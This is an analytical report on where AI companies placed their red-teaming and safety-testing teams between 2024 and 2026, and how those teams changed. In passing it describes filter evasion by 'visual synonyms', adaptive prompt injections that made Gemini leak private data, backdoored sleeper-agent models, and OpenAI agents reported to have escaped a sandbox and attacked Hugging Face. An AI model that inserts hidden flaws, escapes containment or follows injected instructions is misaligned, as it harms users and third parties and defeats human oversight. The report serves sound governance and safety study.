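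Ahmad and colleagues also show that OpenAI's own staff control much of an external exercise. Employees generally choose the first subjects to test, because they have seen the early test results and know which abilities the developers expect to improve. They also select the testers, decide which version of the model to give them and write the instructions. The testers can then refine or add to the list of subjects. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL·E 3, an image generator, it was more interested in testers who understood misinformation and bias.

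The paper argues for using outside testers partly because they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. They can do that only as far as OpenAI lets them look where its employees have not. The company often gave testers open-ended instructions when it wanted to discover new risks, and these exercises are the most likely to reveal risks it did not expect. Testers of an earlier DALL·E system, for instance, found that they could get past its defenses and generate sexual images by using "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defenses before releasing the system.

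According to the paper, internal testers are more useful in the early stages of planning, or where legal concerns or trade secrets make it impractical to let outsiders in. The version tested also matters, because only a test after launch covers everything a user encounters, including the company's enforcement against abuse. However, the public already has the model by then.

### OpenAI: Preparedness moves inside Safety Systems

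Preparedness, the team responsible for severe-risk testing, went through two heads in its first year and a half. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the first, MIT professor Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, notes that the company did not announce the change publicly. Citing The Information, it adds that the change came days before US senators wrote to chief executive Sam Altman about safety. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced Mądry, and Tejal Patwardhan began managing the team day to day.

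A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person there in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous person's sweeping opinion. If it is even partly right, some of Preparedness's power came from its head's personal standing, and a successor with the same title would not automatically have it.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) gives a slightly different account of the succession, in which Candela and Lilian Weng both oversaw preparedness after Mądry. Weng ran Safety Systems in 2023. If she still did when she took on preparedness, the two teams shared a leader well over a year before OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness within Safety Systems. She left the company in November 2024.

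Candela left the post in spring 2025. That April, he announced on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare, after years of managing people instead of writing code. SiliconANGLE reports that he moved to lead recruiting that year. Both accounts can be true if he went to healthcare first.

OpenAI didn't immediately name another head. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, some focused on capabilities and others on evaluations or safeguards. The company had put all governance of that work under its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews severe-risk tests and advises leadership. Agarwal, who had signed the external red-teaming paper, had been leading the group for two months. The spokesperson said she was in effect heading all the governance work, including judgments about which safeguards were necessary.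 The group's leadership was to rotate every year.

So a person with a background in external red-teaming had gained strong influence over severe-risk decisions, while several other teams supplied the tests themselves. Separating testing from decision-making has the clear advantage that the people who ran a test don't also decide what its result requires, but it makes the work harder to follow. OpenAI's updated framework, published the same day as the Obsolete article, did not name the group's members. One former employee said they "could never really tell what we had promised" on safety or who was working on it, even from inside the company.

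Simulated attacks on OpenAI's own computers were another separate activity. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, a voluntary disclosure from April 2025, describes work with the security firm SpecterOps, whose specialists simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems to find weaknesses and ways to improve detection and response. The report covers this work under security, separately from the work of domain experts who try to make models misbehave. It doesn't name a department as the owner of either activity, but it says the Safety Systems teams model the risks of harmful content.

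In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. SiliconANGLE reported that the position was within Safety Systems. Reports from two years earlier had described Preparedness and Safety Systems as separate teams, so the listing shows that their relationship had changed, but not when.

Whoever took the job would develop threat models, run capability evaluations, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions. This again gave one person much of the work that OpenAI had divided among several teams in the spring. A single head is easier to hold responsible for a missed risk, but that person also runs the evaluations used to judge models against thresholds they set themselves. The work was to directly inform decisions on whether and how to release a model, which gives the head influence over a launch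 but not a veto.

The policy researchers' approach may also have ended up in Safety Systems. *Researcher, Trustworthy AI*, an OpenAI job advertisement that was online in 2026, places the Trustworthy AI team there and describes its subject as "full stack policy problems", almost the phrase Ahmad had used for red-teaming. The similar wording suggests continuity but doesn't prove that the external program moved to that team.

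### Google: reviewers go to trust and safety, researchers to DeepMind

Google made its changes in two steps. In January 2024 Wired reported that the company was splitting up its Responsible Innovation team, which checked AI projects against Google's published principles and had run the ProFair fairness tests. Some of the reviewers moved to trust and safety.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced a larger reorganization in April. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research moved to Google DeepMind to be closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams joined the central trust and safety department, where Pichai promised more investment in testing AI. BRAIDS, the group that built hostile prompts, probably moved to DeepMind, since it had belonged to one of the Responsible AI teams.

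The division made sense because it put researchers beside the model's developers and reviewers beside the staff who already handled abuse of finished products. But DeepMind was also responsible for making Gemini, Google's main family of models, as capable as possible, and in October 2024 it took over the team for the Gemini app, a major product. Testers who moved to DeepMind gained better access to the developers and came under the leadership responsible for both the model and the app.

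Google still had more than one red team after these changes. The Content Adversarial Red Team, which tests models and products for harmful content, was most likely part of trust and safety, the department that handles such content. The security organization kept its own AI Red Team to imitate hackers.

DeepMind automated some of its attacks on Gemini. Its 2025 paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* covers prompt injection against an assistant that can read e-mail and use other software on a person's behalf. DeepMind's programs generated hidden instructions meant to make Gemini send out private information, then revised them based on Gemini's responses until one worked. Several defenses that had stopped a fixed set of attacks did much worse against attacks that adapted to them. The researchers also used successful attacks to train Gemini to resist them.

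Stealing private data through a hidden instruction is a security problem, but here a research laboratory did the testing. A practical reason was that the remedy included retraining the model, which a conventional security team could not have done alone. Google's departments therefore aren't neatly divided by kind of harm, and either the security organization or DeepMind might be the first to deal with a prompt injection.

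### Anthropic: several kinds of testers

Anthropic had also divided its red-teaming by the end of 2025, but its arrangement is better documented. The Frontier Red Team, which was part of the policy division, studied severe threats. Goldman (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* that the team had about 15 researchers, including a bioengineering specialist and three physicists. Anthropic's other safety and security teams were under the company's technical leadership.

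Logan Graham, who heads the Frontier Red Team, told Goldman that an ordinary security red team protects a company from outside attackers, whereas his protects society from the company's own models. His researchers try to learn how a model could help someone cause harm, and what the next generation of models may be able to do.

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of a public set of hacking challenges within five attempts, compared with about 5 percent for the company's best model a year earlier. In a small study of planning for a biological weapon, novices with access to the model did somewhat better than those without it. Even the highest-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Anthropic concluded that the model couldn't reliably guide a novice through the key steps, but that its models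 were getting closer to the threshold for stricter safeguards.

Some of this work required government involvement. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude in a classified environment because nuclear weapons information was too sensitive for the company to handle in the usual way. A policy division already has contacts with such agencies, which is one practical argument for keeping the team there.

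In 2024, Anthropic's trust and safety department tested models against the company's usage rules. Before Anthropic released Claude 3, its first models to accept images, the department tested them for risks in both images and text. Outside testers also checked how well the models refused harmful requests. For policy vulnerability testing on elections, experts first probed the model by hand, and a language model could then turn their prompts into hundreds or thousands of variations. Anthropic used the same method for national security threats. The group testing against usage rules and the group testing for national security threats differed mainly in the harms they studied, and they could share techniques.

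Goldman describes a safeguards team under technical leadership that worked on Claude's ability to recognize and refuse harmful requests, including ones that might encourage self-harm. By August 2025, policy vulnerability testing was part of the Safeguards team's work, according to Anthropic's post *Building safeguards for Claude*. So the testers who had belonged to trust and safety in 2024 were probably under technical leadership by then, close to the people who could correct the model's refusals.

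Evan Hubinger announced Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team in January 2024. Its task was to attack the company's own methods for making models safe. In the team's first major project, *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, and the hidden behavior persisted in the largest models. The result mattered to every other tester at the company because a model might pass their tests and still contain a fault that the tests did not trigger.

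This kind of red-teaming would fit poorly in either policy or trust and safety. Researchers need to train models with known faults and see whether the company's methods find or remove those faults. The findings also help evaluate alignment research itself, so the team has to criticize the work of close colleagues.

### The argument over a red team under policy

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who led the policy division, told Goldman that putting the Frontier Red Team in that division was a "very intentional decision". He wanted the team to produce evidence for both the company's decisions and public debate. The team therefore had an explicit duty to publicize its findings, which Goldman found unusual among AI companies. In August 2025 it started a blog called Red, and team member Keane Lucas spoke at DEF CON about Claude's successes and failures in hacking contests.

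The Frontier Red Team's explicit duty to publish set it apart, and it answers a common objection to internal red teams, that an employer can bury what they find. Anthropic's decision to place the team under policy was less novel than it looked in 2025. OpenAI's external red-teaming had also developed among policy researchers, and Clark had led policy at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. But a red team in a policy department isn't necessarily free to discuss its results, and Brundage cited limits on publishing among his reasons for leaving OpenAI.

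Jen Weedon, a Columbia University lecturer who researches red-teaming, told Goldman that a red team's position in the organization shapes its incentives. In her view, Anthropic's choice signals that it sees catastrophic risks as political, reputational and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. She thought this probably gave the company leverage in Washington, but also showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy".

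Her analysis suggests that a team reporting to policy faces two opposite temptations. It gains attention when it finds something alarming, particularly about national security, so it may neglect less dramatic faults that hurt ordinary users. But it also belongs to the department that manages relations with governments, and that department may prefer findings that make the company look responsible. People could act on either temptation without falsifying a result, by choosing what to test and what to announce.

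Anthropic's commercial interest adds to the concern. Wendy Anderson, a former US Defense Department staffer, told Goldman that trust often speeds a company's growth and helps determine who gets the most valuable government work. Clark acknowledged that he expected the team's work to lead to a far larger market for AI, though he said its main purpose was to understand safety. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt competitors. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". The exchange shows how easily a rival can dismiss a warning from a policy department, though it doesn't establish anyone's motives.

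Outsiders also have trouble checking the warnings. Clark said he trusted some of the team's hacking tests because Anthropic had never published them, so no model could have learned the answers in advance. That is a good reason to keep the tests secret, but it leaves other researchers unable to repeat them and reliant on the company's description of how hard they were and how well Claude did.

Policy staff are at least somewhat separate from the people who train and sell the model, so none of this makes a technical department the safer choice. Anthropic, however, presented the Frontier Red Team as a support for rapid development as well as a check on it. In a March 2025 post, it argued that the team helped it "move faster, not slower", because setting tests and thresholds in advance let it develop models with more confidence.

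Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the arrangement's success would depend on whether Anthropic put its business interests second when its policy team raised legitimate national security concerns. He thought nobody could yet know whether it would, because that would depend on who was leading the company at the time. The placement gives the team a senior advocate in Clark but does not give him the power to stop a launch.

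### Meta: experts for the model, software for product reviews

Meta continued to describe its testers mainly by their expertise. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, its July 2024 report on a new family of language models, lists specialists in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning, responsible AI and integrity (Meta's term for work against abuse of its platforms), along with multilingual content specialists who knew particular countries. The range of expertise resembles that of the Llama 2 exercise a year earlier, and neither description identifies the executive in charge.

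The Llama 3 report pays more attention to dangerous capabilities. In one study, 62 employee volunteers attempted simulated cyberattacks with and without the model's help, and Meta found that the model did not significantly improve their performance. The study tested whether the model made people better at carrying out cyberattacks, which the Llama 2 developers' count of forbidden answers per hour could not show.

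Meta had a different process for its apps, in which employees reviewed planned changes to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, young people and society. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complicated issues. According to the documents, Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety.

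A risk reviewer examines a plan and doesn't have to attack the product, so the review isn't red-teaming. But the review can determine whether anyone red-teams the product. If a team describes a feature as routine and the software classifies it that way, the feature may reach the public without a specialist having looked for ways to abuse it. Automation makes sense for small, repetitive changes, such as menu edits, and consistent rules may catch things that a tired reviewer misses. The questionnaire is the weak point because the people who want to launch the feature fill it out.

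Meta's reorganization of its AI staff also focused on building products and models. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, formerly head of the data company Scale AI. By August it had four groups, covering the most advanced models, long-term research, products and infrastructure. None was described as a safety or red-teaming group. Testers could have worked in any of the four or elsewhere in Meta, so the new structure left outsiders no clearer about who owned red-teaming than they had been at the end of 2023.

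### Microsoft: separate from products, and from the people who write the rules

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests how systems behave, was still separate from the product teams that had to fix the problems it found. It was also separate from the Office of Responsible AI, part of the company's legal and policy side. That office sets the internal rules for responsible AI and reviews especially sensitive uses, so it could decide what the rules required when the red team found a harmful output.

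This arrangement keeps the testers from writing the standard they test against. It also makes cooperation essential, because the Office of Responsible AI can't enforce a rule against a fault it doesn't know about.

In June 2025 Microsoft moved its security chief to Cloud + AI, the division that builds its Azure cloud services. This alone does not show that the AI Red Team moved too, because only the people who report to him would have moved with him, and Microsoft had placed the team within Threat Intelligence in early 2023. If the team did move, it would have been in the same division as many of the AI services it tests. It could still have been independent of individual product teams, but a dispute over a launch would have gone to an executive responsible for both sides.

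## 2026: OpenAI puts safety under research and other companies redraw their teams

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research. A few weeks later it denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded Preparedness, the team that tests for severe risks. In March Anthropic had moved its Frontier Red Team into a new institute, where the team remained under Jack Clark. By November both companies had agreed to let outside evaluators examine their internal systems, though on different terms.

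### OpenAI: the safety teams join research

OpenAI advertised for a head of its Preparedness team in December 2025. In February it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, at about the same time. Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that the company moved the team's seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". Mission Alignment existed to promote OpenAI's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and it had no known red-teaming role. But Miles Brundage had handed it some of AGI Readiness's projects in October 2024, so any still running 16 months later needed a new team.

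WIRED's *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (2026) made the larger change public on July 10. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment, took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told staff that week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese.

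The newsletter writer aidatumpoint adds in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* that Glaese reports to Chen. A small newsletter is a weak source, but the claim is plausible because Chen heads research and announced the change himself. If so, the testers would report up through Jain, Glaese and then Chen.

Heidecke's career also helps explain how Preparedness ended up inside Safety Systems. Maxwell Zeff reports in WIRED that Heidecke took over Safety Systems in 2024 after Lilian Weng left OpenAI, so Weng was probably still running the department when she helped oversee preparedness earlier that year. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists preparedness evaluations among Heidecke's responsibilities.

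Achiam announced his departure in the same week as Heidecke. Sandhini Agarwal, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on external red-teaming and later led the Safety Advisory Group, left around the same time, in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). She may already have stepped down as the group's leader, since the role rotates yearly.

Zeff reports that Heidecke left after the reorganization but doesn't give a reason, so the exit may not have been a protest against the merger.

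### Earlier influence or more independence

In the parts of the memo that Zeff quotes, Chen justified the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told WIRED that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The argument for putting safety under research is serious. A red team that first receives a model two weeks before launch can ask for extra filters or a delay, but by then it is usually too late to change the training. Testers who know months ahead which abilities the researchers hope to improve can prepare their tests and report faults while the model is still changing. They may also get access to unfinished versions more easily if their own vice president controls those versions.

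Unnamed critics cited by The Next Web counter that a safety team inside research has less independence than a separate one, and less leverage to delay or block a product. As head of alignment, Glaese was responsible for making models follow human intentions, and she now also supervises people who test whether they do. A red-team finding that a model deceives its users would reflect badly on work she oversees. She might act on it faster than anyone else, since she can order the repair, but she could also decide that the finding was less serious than the testers thought.

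OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same week as the memo. The company said the model showed worrying kinds of misaligned behavior compared with its predecessors. The people who assess such behavior before the next release will probably report to the executive responsible for preventing it.

However, the merger did not put testers under the product business. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was to keep running products after Fidji Simo gave up her post as chief executive of applications. If Jain's staff find a fault in a new ChatGPT feature, they can take it to Glaese and Chen, who aren't responsible for that product's sales. But the researchers who build a new model probably share those superiors with the staff who test it, so the critics' objection is stronger for model releases than for feature launches.

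Zeff's article doesn't say who managed Heidecke before July, so it's unclear how much independence the teams lost that month. The Next Web writes that OpenAI had folded its safety organization into research for the second time in less than two years, but doesn't identify the first. The closest match is the end of Superalignment in May 2024, but that was 26 months earlier. If Safety Systems already reported to a research executive, the memo changed the manager's name and title more than the testers' independence.

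### The dispute over Preparedness

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. According to The Next Web's summary, senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. OpenAI reportedly described this as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. The report was more damaging because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July.

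"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement sent to at least three outlets. The spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

Engadget apologized for inaccurate information in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head. ETV Bharat put the denial in its headline, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but kept its article and pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

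Both sides agree that Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness and that different people lead the work on different kinds of severe risk. The Next Web reports that he stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of AI that improves itself. He may be the leader for self-improvement whom the spokesperson mentioned, but no one has confirmed this.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether those leaders and their staff still form a team. The newspaper reported that the specialists now belong to other teams and Preparedness no longer exists as a unit, while OpenAI says Preparedness continues without Scandinaro. OpenAI didn't name a successor or say how many people are on the team, so its statement doesn't establish whether Preparedness still has its own staff and budget. But the other outlets had the newspaper's account without documents that would settle the matter, and Engadget found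 OpenAI's denial convincing enough to issue a correction. The safest conclusion is that the work continued under Jain and that nobody publicly held the title of head of Preparedness.

OpenAI had also divided the work this way after Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left the post in spring 2025. Someone held the post for only about five of the roughly 16 months that followed.

Dividing the work by subject has advantages. The Next Web argues that a central risk team can end up filing warnings and forgetting them, and that specialists who sit with engineers may get faults fixed more easily. A biologist and a hacker also need very different tests, so a shared manager may not be able to judge either's work in detail.

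Dividing risks by subject may leave no leader responsible for a risk that spans several. The Hugging Face attack, for instance, involved hacking skill, agents acting together without permission and a failure to contain them. A leader for cybersecurity might have looked only at the first. The Next Web warned in its original article that no single team now had a complete view. OpenAI's later statement partly answers this concern, because Jain supervises all three leaders. But she also runs the rest of Safety Systems, while Scandinaro's job was to think only about severe risks.

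According to the advertisement Scandinaro answered, the head of Preparedness would be responsible for setting risk thresholds as well as running the tests. Neither summaries of the Financial Times' account nor OpenAI's denial identifies who took over the thresholds. If each subject leader now sets them, a cybersecurity specialist could apply a stricter standard than a biologist even though no one decided that the standards should differ. Jain's position suggests that she is meant to prevent such unplanned differences.

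OpenAI added a different kind of red-teaming after the July attack. In November it described how teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from its research systems by reaching the live internet, getting past security boundaries or contacting agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI began these tests after rebuilding the systems so that models in training have no internet connection. In its description, OpenAI didn't specify whether a security or research department runs the tests. Either could, since the tests concern networks and permissions but the attackers are models that the research department is training.

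### Anthropic: the Frontier Red Team joins an institute

Anthropic made a smaller formal change. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported on March 11 that the company had formed the Anthropic Institute from three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, Economic Research, and Societal Impacts, which studies how people use Claude. Clark leads the institute and has the new title of head of public benefit.

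At the same time, Anthropic appointed Sarah Heck, formerly of the payments company Stripe, to lead its Public Policy team, which drafts proposals for lawmakers and was to open an office in Washington. The people who study dangerous capabilities now have a different team leader from those who lobby on AI legislation, but they still report to the co-founder who had defended putting them in policy.

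The institute also puts the red team alongside two teams that publish research on AI's effects on society, which suits a group with a duty to publicize its findings. It is less clear whether the move brings the testers closer to model development. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who joined the institute, came partly to connect the company's economic research with model training, which suggests that this connection did not already exist.

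An Anthropic job advertisement that was online in April 2026, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*, seems to conflict with the March announcement. It describes the group as "a technical research team within Anthropic’s Policy organization". The company may have reused older text, or the institute and Heck's team may both have belonged to a wider policy organization. The March announcement is better evidence because it was about the new structure, while the advertisement mentions the department only in passing. Clark is probably the senior executive in either case.

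According to the advertisement, the team planned in 2026 to concentrate on self-improving, highly autonomous AI systems, especially those that can affect the physical world. The new hire would focus less than colleagues on sudden catastrophes and more on harms that emerge as AI spreads through the economy. One suggested project was to red-team models without safeguards to find out whether someone could use them to control other people. Another was to build and study a business that an AI runs by itself.

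SiliconANGLE described the team's role more narrowly, as responsibility for cybersecurity risks. Its example was a project in which the team had Claude search Firefox's code for vulnerabilities, then tested whether Claude could develop exploits for them without help. Such a project measures a dangerous capability and also gives the browser's developers a list of flaws to fix.

The advertised role is advisory. The researcher would help "shape" decisions on products, safeguards and training, and work closely with the Safeguards team. Neither the advertisement nor SiliconANGLE's report identifies who runs the tests that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires before a release, so the company's best-known red team may not run all of them.

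### Outside evaluators move in

For years, developers had set the terms of each red-teaming exercise with outsiders. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began offering arrangements in which outside evaluators spend months inside the company and can examine how it trains and monitors its models.

Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, METR's staff were to get "employee-like access" to Anthropic's hardware, offices, internal tools and systems. Anthropic told employees to share information with METR, with some exceptions, including the internal designs of its models (model architectures), because it considered the risk of a leak too high.

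OpenAI ran a pilot with the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to assess its safety systems. METR said afterwards that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR was allowed to share. OpenAI then signed agreements with four organizations on November 16 to evaluate alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, before a model reaches the public.

ITPro lists the assignments. METR was to carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Transluce was to look for gaps in the alignment evaluations OpenAI runs itself after the main stage of training, so it checks the company's testers as well as its models. Goodfire was to analyze models during training to help find faults. That work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire's role is closer to a specialist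 contractor's, though it will also publish its findings.

Apollo Research has the assignment that most resembles red-teaming. It is to place six people at OpenAI for four months, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They are to check four claims:

- a. OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- b. Strong evaluations and red-teaming cannot bring out such behavior.
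- c. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- d. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A conventional red team could test the second claim with prompts and simulated tasks. Testing the others requires training data, records of internal use and access to monitoring systems, which explains why Apollo wanted to be inside the company. Even with that access, testing the third claim depends on how complete OpenAI's records are, because Apollo would find little evidence of an attempt that nobody recorded.

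Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

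These terms are less generous than Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that OpenAI appeared to be retreating from the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made a more detailed criticism in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report copied by HeadTopics. She said only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

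Being able to talk to employees matters because a red-teamer who knows only the official documents will tend to test the dangers the company has already written down. An engineer can tell an evaluator which monitoring system breaks down or which odd result nobody followed up. Von Arx similarly said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people outside the list. A narrower assignment may also help, because four groups with defined questions are more likely to finish their work than one group with a general invitation to look around. But Anthropic told its employees to share information unless it fell into an excluded category, while Apollo needs OpenAI's approval to speak with employees outside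 the list.

In the autumn OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which gave its staff a reason for caution. The Journal reported that the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising concerns. The three dispute this account and say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

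Korbak, Wang and Balesni had jobs that involved the kind of contact embedded evaluators need. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and that Balesni worked on alignment evaluations. They addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, and warned that colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are interested parties, and OpenAI may have had good grounds to protect its designs, which Anthropic also withholds from METR. Still, employees who have seen three colleagues dismissed after talking to an outsider will probably be careful about what they tell other outsiders.

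Lama Ahmad links OpenAI's new program to its old one. She led the company's red-teaming from the Policy Research team in 2024, and later spoke to NPR as OpenAI's "frontier assurances lead" about the evaluators' access. Her department isn't clear from her new title, but the company evidently still relied on her for work with outside testers after the policy team had gone.

None of this gives METR or Apollo a say over launches, so neither owns red-teaming in that sense. Apollo says its agreement lets it publish reports. That may still strengthen the position of the developer's own testers, who can expect an outsider to discover a fault that managers chose to ignore.

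### Google: a content red team beside DeepMind

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, records that the company's Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, or nearly seven a week. The exercises covered text, audio, images, video and AI agents, and child safety was among the main subjects. The team's specialists work without a fixed script and imitate malicious users to find risks that standard evaluations might miss, while automated attacks broaden the testing.

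The name is also a change in Google's terminology. At DEF CON in 2023, the company's speakers distinguished this kind of work from red-teaming, so someone comparing the two accounts could mistake the new term for a new activity.

The figure of 350 measures effort. An exercise might last an afternoon or a month, and a large number could mean thorough testing or shallow testing of many products. To judge the team's influence, an outsider would need to know how often its findings changed a model or delayed a launch.

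Laurie Richardson, the vice president in charge of trust and safety, signed the report's foreword. The Content Adversarial Red Team is probably in her department, and the foreword is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because she was introducing work from across the company. Google also has a Novel AI Testing team, which leads evaluations of new kinds of systems, including advanced agents and Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's own data.

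Agents are harder to red-team than chatbots because a successful attack may affect real websites. Google therefore built a sandbox, an artificial environment that imitates online services and attacks on them, where testers can see whether an attack works on an agent without harming the public web. Google was also introducing "Buddy Agents", programs that monitor the agent under test and assess whether it follows the rules.

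Security researchers also remained involved. They write a varied set of attacks on the agent in the Chrome browser, and language models produce further versions. The automated system then tries to derail the agent, prioritizing attacks that would affect many people or do serious damage. DeepMind used a similar method against Gemini in 2025, although the target here is a feature of a particular product.

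DeepMind has the stronger position when Google decides on a new model, because its Launch Review forum approves model releases. If the Content Adversarial Red Team finds a serious fault in a Gemini model, a forum at the lab that develops Gemini decides whether to release the model. Applications go through centralized risk reviews and other forums, so a fault in one can go to reviewers elsewhere in Google. Placing the red team in trust and safety would keep its managers separate from the model's developers, but the team would still have to persuade a forum at DeepMind.

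### Microsoft: the red team looks for outside help

Microsoft expanded its AI Red Team by funding and recruiting outsiders. The company's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) as an extension of the team. Microsoft gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents for research on AI safety and security. The gifts came with no required results, so the laboratories can pursue questions with no immediate value to a Microsoft product.

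EXTRA also includes a network of specialists who can join red-teaming when the internal team lacks expertise, for example in a language or type of attack. OpenAI started a similar network in 2023, though it had relied on outsiders from early on. Microsoft turned to outsiders after deciding that its internal team could not cover everything.

Microsoft now describes the work as including misuse, harm in different languages and "alignment failures" as well as security. The team, which began with cybersecurity experts, therefore claims to do all four kinds of work called red-teaming, though it may do some more often than others.

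The announcement appeared on Microsoft's security website and quotes Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, on governance. Her inclusion shows that the red team cooperates with the responsible-AI side of the company, but not that she manages it. The announcement names no executive above the team. It also doesn't specify whether the team tests models that Microsoft trains itself, as well as products it builds on other companies' models. This would matter for independence, because Microsoft is the customer when it tests a model from OpenAI and the developer when it tests its own.

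### The five companies in December 2026

The table gives the latest evidence for each unit up to December 2026. Some of it is older, particularly for Meta, where it dates from 2024. "Not established" means the sources in the row don't identify the department or executive, though the company may have made this public elsewhere.

| Company | Unit | Kind of red-teaming | Department | Executive | Date and source |
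|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Systems | Harmful content and safeguards | Research and safety | Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese | July 2026: Zeff |
| OpenAI | Preparedness (existence as a team disputed) | Dangerous capabilities | Under the head of safety | Saachi Jain | August 2026: The Next Web; Engadget |
| OpenAI | Models that attack research systems | Escape from containment | Not established | Not established | November 2026: OpenAI |
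| OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Alignment, monitoring and safeguards | Outside organizations | Not established; Lama Ahmad spoke for the program | November 2026: ITPro; HeadTopics |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team | Dangerous capabilities and emerging risks | Anthropic Institute; policy organization in the job advertisement | Jack Clark | March and April 2026: SiliconANGLE; Anthropic |
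| Anthropic | Safeguards | Breaches of usage rules | Technical leadership | Not established | 2025: Goldman; Anthropic's post on safeguards |
| Anthropic | METR | Outside evaluation with employee-like access | Outside organization | Not established | October 2026: Hindustan Times |
| Google | Content Adversarial Red Team | Harmful content | Probably trust and safety | Not established | February 2026: Google |
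| Google | Novel AI Testing | New systems, including agents | Not established | Not established | February 2026: Google |
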